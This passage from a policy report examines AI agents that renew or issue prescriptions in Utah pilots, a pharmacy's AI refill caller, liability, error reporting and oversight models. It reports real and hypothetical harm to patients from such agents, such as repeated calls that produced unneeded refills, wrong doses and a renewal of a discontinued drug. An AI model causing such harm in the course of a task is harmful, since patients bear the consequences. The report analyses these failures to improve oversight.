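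| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and choose the first treatment | Mistaking another skin condition for acne |

Legion's agent has limits similar to those on Doctronic's. It can't diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch a patient to another medicine, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. But the drugs it renews treat conditions that few blood tests can track, so it depends even more on what patients say about themselves. The man with undiagnosed mania who felt full of energy would be a hard case for Legion too, although its rules name mania as a reason to call a clinician.

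Legion also has to meet pass marks, which Doctronic's signed agreement does not set. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its decisions on the first 250 requests, which they review before release, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

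The first pass mark is fairly demanding. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99% would have about an 89% chance. Doctronic would probably not pass, whether its rate is taken as the 91% of renewals that the first physician accepted or the 97% that at least one of two physicians accepted. However, a pass mark becomes easier to meet if reviewers approve recommendations out of habit, because this raises the agreement rate.

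Nolla's pilot goes further than the others because its agent can write a first prescription. Utah approved it in October 2026, with three stages of physician review and a price starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). When an agent renews a prescription, a clinician has already made a diagnosis, and the patient has usually taken the drug for months without serious trouble. With a first prescription, nobody knows how the patient will react to the drug, and the pharmacist has no earlier prescription to compare it with.

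Errors may be more common than with renewals, but they should do less harm, because a wrong cream is much less dangerous than a wrong dose of apixaban. Nolla is allowed to use only approved treatments applied to the skin, so treating rosacea as acne would probably irritate the skin and delay the right treatment.

That reasoning applies only while the limits stay narrow. Other acne treatments include isotretinoin, a capsule that can cause severe birth defects. Mello warns of scope creep, in which officials approve one use of AI and soon have much more of it than they expected. Doctronic is already in talks to expand to Arizona and Wyoming.

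*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined Utah's programme. Health systems hold the test results and notes that Doctronic's critics want its agent to see. Their involvement could reduce renewal errors, but only if they give an agent access to those records.

### Kinney Drugs' phone assistant

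In May 2026 Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York, introduced an AI assistant for refills. Synerio built the assistant, and Kinney named it Burt after the chain's founder. It replaced a touch-tone phone system and called customers to offer refills. Alfred (2026) interviewed nearly a dozen customers for *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, an article on the news site VTDigger.

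The assistant called Kathy Callaghan nearly every day. She couldn't make out which drug it was naming, assumed she was running out and approved the refill. She ended up with four bottles of a medicine she takes twice a week. Other customers reported that the assistant couldn't find their accounts, ordered the wrong dose or failed to tell them a refill was ready. Delays also grew between a physician's order and the pharmacy processing it. Maria Aveni, an anaesthesiologist, had to wait for a medicine her physician had ordered and was relieved it wasn't a lifesaving one. She started going to the pharmacy in person, but some rural customers without easy transport couldn't.

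Most of these failures are medication errors under the broad definition. If the assistant can't find an account, or a bottle stays on the shelf because nobody told the customer it was ready, the patient may miss doses, which is an error of omission. A customer who is wrongly told that she has no prescription on file may also miss doses because she stops trying to fill it.

The unwanted refills would probably not count as errors under California's law, which covers variations from what was prescribed, because each bottle may have matched a valid prescription. They can still cause harm later. If Callaghan's physician lowers her dose, she will have months of the old strength at home.

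The assistant's only safeguard against an unneeded refill was the customer's "yes", and Callaghan said yes because she trusted the pharmacy. An agent could check whether the patient needs the medicine, for example by asking how many tablets she has left. Ordinary software could also have stopped the second bottle by checking the date of the last fill, much as insurers often refuse to pay for early refills.

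Kinney told Alfred that it knew some patients had been frustrated, especially during the rollout, and that it was reviewing each concern and trying to reach each patient. It had introduced the assistant to take over repetitive tasks and give pharmacists more time, a sensible goal in a state with a shortage of pharmacists. One director said the assistant was reducing calls to the pharmacy, but customers told Alfred that they were turning to pharmacists more often because of problems with it. Fewer calls could mean that the assistant was answering people's questions, or that people had given up on the phone.

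Kinney had returned to its touch-tone system by 11 August (Valley News, 2026). Its president, John Marraffa, admitted that the company had not got the customer experience "right" but defended the assistant's security, according to VTDigger. Kinney kept the assistant for text messages about refills, but customers must now opt in. Previously, giving the pharmacy a phone number counted as agreeing to deal with the assistant.

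Nobody has published a count of errors or harm at Kinney, and Alfred reports no injuries. A dozen unhappy customers can show that these failures happened, but not how often, or that the assistant caused every delay, since understaffing can also slow a pharmacy. The company could find out by using its own records to compare how long patients waited for refills before and after May, and to count how many bottles went uncollected or came too early.

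Amazon Pharmacy could compare its new label-writing system with the old one because its pharmacists were already recording near misses. Utah has no such baseline for ordinary prescription renewals.

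## Responsibility and reporting when an agent errs

Suppose Doctronic's pilot has reached Phase Three, in which physicians check only 5% to 10% of renewals. A woman asks for more lisinopril. Her cardiologist stopped it in June because her potassium was too high, but she thought he meant a short break and kept the bottle. The fill record doesn't show that he stopped the drug, so the agent renews it for 90 days. Five weeks later she feels weak, and an emergency department finds that her potassium is 6.4 mmol/L, high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. She recovers after two nights in hospital.

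This is a medication error because the cardiologist's note could have prevented it. It belongs in category F of the NCC MERP index, which covers temporary harm that leads to a hospital stay.

### Who could notice the mistake

| Person | What they might notice | Whom they would probably tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, on the day | The renewal came from an AI system, though it matches every earlier fill | A Doctronic physician |
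| Physician checking a sample, within weeks | Little, because the file lacks the cardiologist's note | Doctronic |
| Emergency physician, in week five | High potassium, and a drug that raises it | Her family doctor or cardiologist |
| Cardiologist, at the next visit | She is taking a drug he stopped | The patient, and perhaps the pharmacy |

The emergency physician and the cardiologist are the most likely to recognise the error, but the state's agreement with Doctronic does not require either of them to report it.

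The emergency physician may not know that an agent was involved. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell the patient and the pharmacist, but nobody else. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, each renewal goes out in the name of a physician at an affiliated medical practice. The emergency physician would presumably see that name on the bottle and assume that a doctor had made the decision.

The patient knows, but she may not think to mention it. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) recommends that clinicians ask patients whether they have used an AI chatbot for advice about their medicines or symptoms. It cites a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, 29% of whom had never had a patient disclose using AI. The question would need to be slightly broader to cover renewals, since this woman asked for tablets, not advice.

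### Five parties instead of one

If the patient's family doctor had renewed her lisinopril, the line of responsibility would be short. In an August 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues describe it as a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer. According to Nonalgorithmic, they trace responsibility for an automated renewal through five parties: the developer, the state agency, the pharmacy, a contracted physician who had checked some earlier requests, and the patient, who had accepted the terms of service.

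A patient harmed by an agent would most obviously sue its developer. In the agreement for Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division promise not to take action against the company for the renewals themselves, which would otherwise be unlawful. But anyone the agent harms keeps every legal remedy. Doctronic also promised to hold the two agencies harmless from claims arising from the pilot, so it would have to pay if a patient sued the agencies and won.

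Under the current terms, the woman has a physician-patient relationship with the physician named on the renewal, and the renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine, "whether or not" the physician looked at it. She could therefore try to sue the physician for malpractice. The physician would probably keep their licence, though, because the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a physician who is only named on the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

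The protection may not cover a physician who reads and approves a renewal in Phase One, because that physician does more than lend a name. If so, the threat of discipline is greater while physicians are checking everything than after the agent starts working alone.

The pharmacist gets no such protection. In Phase Three, she may be the only licensed person who sees the prescription before the patient takes the medicine, and she has less information than the agent had.

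Under the terms, a patient may also have to cover Doctronic's losses from a claim caused by her knowingly giving false or materially incomplete information. This shouldn't affect the woman on lisinopril, who made an honest mistake, but it could affect a man who hides a bipolar diagnosis to get his sertraline, although the agent's interview relies on patients to volunteer that kind of fact.

Existing law covers these cases poorly. When an AI system only advises, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. That view covers Phase One, but not prescription renewals issued without a clinician's decision.

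Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer that adequately warns the prescriber has met its duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine may also shield developers whose systems advise physicians, but not those whose systems advise patients directly. They leave aside renewals like Doctronic's because these raise separate questions about licensing and whether a company may practise medicine. Doctronic could argue that the named physician is an intermediary, but a patient's lawyer would reply that a physician who never saw the case couldn't have passed on a warning.

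Disclaimers may not protect a developer. In May 2025 a US federal court let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead despite the disclaimers in its terms. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the decision.

### Doctronic's terms of service, before and after

In its older terms, Doctronic (2024) warned that its service was "frequently incorrect" and barred people without a primary care physician from using it. The Utah pilot, which came later, aims to help such people.

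In March 2026 Stanford Law School pointed out that Doctronic's disclaimers left accountability for errors unclear. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed changing the disclaimers. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes a physician to malpractice claims, and that the company might use the disclaimers in court to limit its duty of care.

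| | Terms the state objected to | Current terms for renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-patient relationship | None | Yes, with the named physician |
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable" | The company no longer disclaims it |
| Most the company would pay | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | The limits of its insurance |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration | Individual arbitration |

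A patient paying $4 a renewal would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months for her fees to exceed $200, so in practice the cap was $200, which would cover very little of a two-night hospital stay.

Doctronic had added the new provisions to its *Terms of Service* by late June, and Utah's slides for its medical licensing board list the change as an improvement to the pilot. Jaiswal and colleagues' article, published on 31 August, therefore describes clauses on the physician-patient relationship and damages that no longer applied to renewals. Nonalgorithmic repeated the outdated description in November.

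The office had proposed removing the cap for renewals, and Doctronic replaced it with another limit. The terms don't give the size of the insurance policy, and they apply the limit to the company's "aggregate liability", which could mean the total for all patients. A shared limit matters because one flaw in an agent can harm many people. If the policy paid at most $5 million and 1,000 patients had valid claims, they would get no more than $5,000 each on average.

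Those patients also couldn't sue as a group, because the terms forbid class actions. Each would have to try to settle informally for 30 days and then go to a private arbitrator or a small claims court. Patients can opt out of arbitration, but only by sending written notice to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. The woman on lisinopril became ill in week five, so if she registered on the day of her renewal, she had already missed the deadline.

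### The missing duty to keep records

The woman needs a record of the interview to show what went wrong. If she told the agent that her cardiologist wanted her to take a break from lisinopril, the agent ignored a clear warning. If she never mentioned it, the agent had no way of knowing. Who is at fault and what needs to be fixed depend on which of these happened.

Utah normally requires telehealth providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to patients. The agreement waives this duty for Doctronic's agent. The waiver is hard to justify because the agreement also requires the company to log every decision point for review, so much of the record should exist anyway.

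The gap may be smaller in practice. Doctronic's current terms exclude renewal records from the content it may delete when it closes an account. Federal privacy law, which Utah can't waive, generally gives patients a right to copies of records a healthcare provider holds about them, but it doesn't require the provider to create a medical record or set how long the provider must keep one. Restoring the ordinary state duty would be simpler and should cost Doctronic little.

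### What Doctronic has to report

The agreement requires a monthly report to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which includes:

- how many renewal requests the agent accepted and how many it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- trends that the company's physicians have noticed
- information about complaints
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without names

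Doctronic must also report any complaint it receives and any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must give the state a final report covering harm to users, complaints and lawsuits. If the state extends the pilot by a year, that report will presumably not be due until late 2027.

The duty to report harm is weaker than it looks. The agreement sets no deadline for reporting an individual case, while California gives pharmacies 14 days from discovery. The agreement also covers only outcomes "resulting from" a renewal, whereas the NCC MERP index includes errors that may have contributed to harm. If the woman on lisinopril had also been dehydrated that week, Doctronic could honestly conclude that the renewal wasn't the cause.

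Above all, Doctronic has to learn of the error. Patients can complain to the company or directly to the state, and Doctronic has to tell them so before the interview begins. But a patient who doesn't connect her illness with the prescription renewal won't know to complain.

Several things have to happen before the state learns of a harm that appears weeks later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians blame the right drug in half of such cases, learn in a fifth of those that an agent renewed it, and tell Doctronic or the state in a fifth of the cases where they learn this. Only 2% of the harm would be reported, or one case if renewals put 50 people in hospital.

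Utah's data therefore include the number of renewals the agent has made but will probably miss most of the harm. California's error reports, by contrast, come without a count of prescriptions.

Doctronic could reduce the problem by asking every patient, 30 days after a renewal, about new symptoms and hospital visits. Its terms already allow it to send messages about "medication follow-ups". The state could also compare the list of renewals with hospital admissions. Some patients would have fallen ill anyway, so both methods would need a comparison group of people whose own clinics renewed the same drugs.

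### Do error-reporting forms mention agents?

California's form for pharmacies includes a question about whether technology was involved in an error. That helps, but the answer could be yes for a barcode scanner or a label printer as well as for an agent. A pharmacy that correctly fills an unsuitable renewal also has nothing to report under California law, so the lisinopril case would not be recorded on the form.

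It is unclear whether national forms for reporting medication errors have a field to record that an agent was involved. Without one, a regulator would have to search the written descriptions for words such as "AI", and would miss cases in which the person reporting didn't know an agent was involved.

A useful error report form would include the agent's name and version, the records it could access, and whether a person approved the decision before it took effect. The version matters because the developer may have since fixed the flaw or introduced a new one. Many clinicians wouldn't know these details, but the developer could provide them if the form identified the prescription.

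### The FDA's position

In the US, the federal government traditionally regulates medical technology and the states regulate medical professionals. An agent that renews prescriptions doesn't fit clearly into either category. Doctronic's executives consider their agent part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. According to Perrone, some experts think the agent now falls under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care.

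The executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders.

The FDA has shown little sign of intervening. In July 2026 a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. Etkin and Joralemon note that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions assumes that a clinician supervises the system, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

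So the states decide, and their approaches differ. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes the resistance mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest, but the lisinopril case would be just as harmful whoever raised it.

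### Four models of oversight

In its slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah sets out four possible long-term models, which it calls hypotheses, and asks the board to help evaluate them. It also lists liability among the policy areas that people asked it to examine.

If the agent works under a physician's oversight, a person remains answerable for its errors. Doctronic's current terms come close to this arrangement on paper. But Oskowitz imagines AI letting doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today, and a physician with thousands of renewals in her name can't know much about any of them.

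If the agent itself were licensed, the FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules as it does for physicians. Patients would know where to complain, and suspending one licence would stop a repeated error everywhere at once. Suspension would also cut off everyone relying on the agent, so the regulator would need a plan for their refills. This approach also depends on the FDA taking a role it has so far avoided.

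**Clinical trials.** Researchers would compare the agent's renewals with ordinary ones and follow both groups of patients. This method is the most likely of the four to detect a case like that of the woman on lisinopril, because trial staff would ask every patient about hospital visits, regardless of who was to blame. But detecting rare harm requires very large trials. If ordinary renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 and the agent's harmed two in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctronic's agent completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months.

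Regulators would check for adverse outcomes, bias and drift (a change in performance as the model or its patients change) throughout the system's life. This would address a weakness of the current pilot, in which physicians' reviews of an early version count as evidence about later ones. It would work only if regulators looked for harm themselves, because if they waited for complaints, they would miss the same cases that Doctronic's reports miss.

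A state could combine these models by running a trial to measure common problems before an agent works alone, then monitoring for rare ones, with a named physician or licence-holder accountable throughout. Any combination would need a record linking each renewal to what happened to the patient afterwards, which the current agreement doesn't require.
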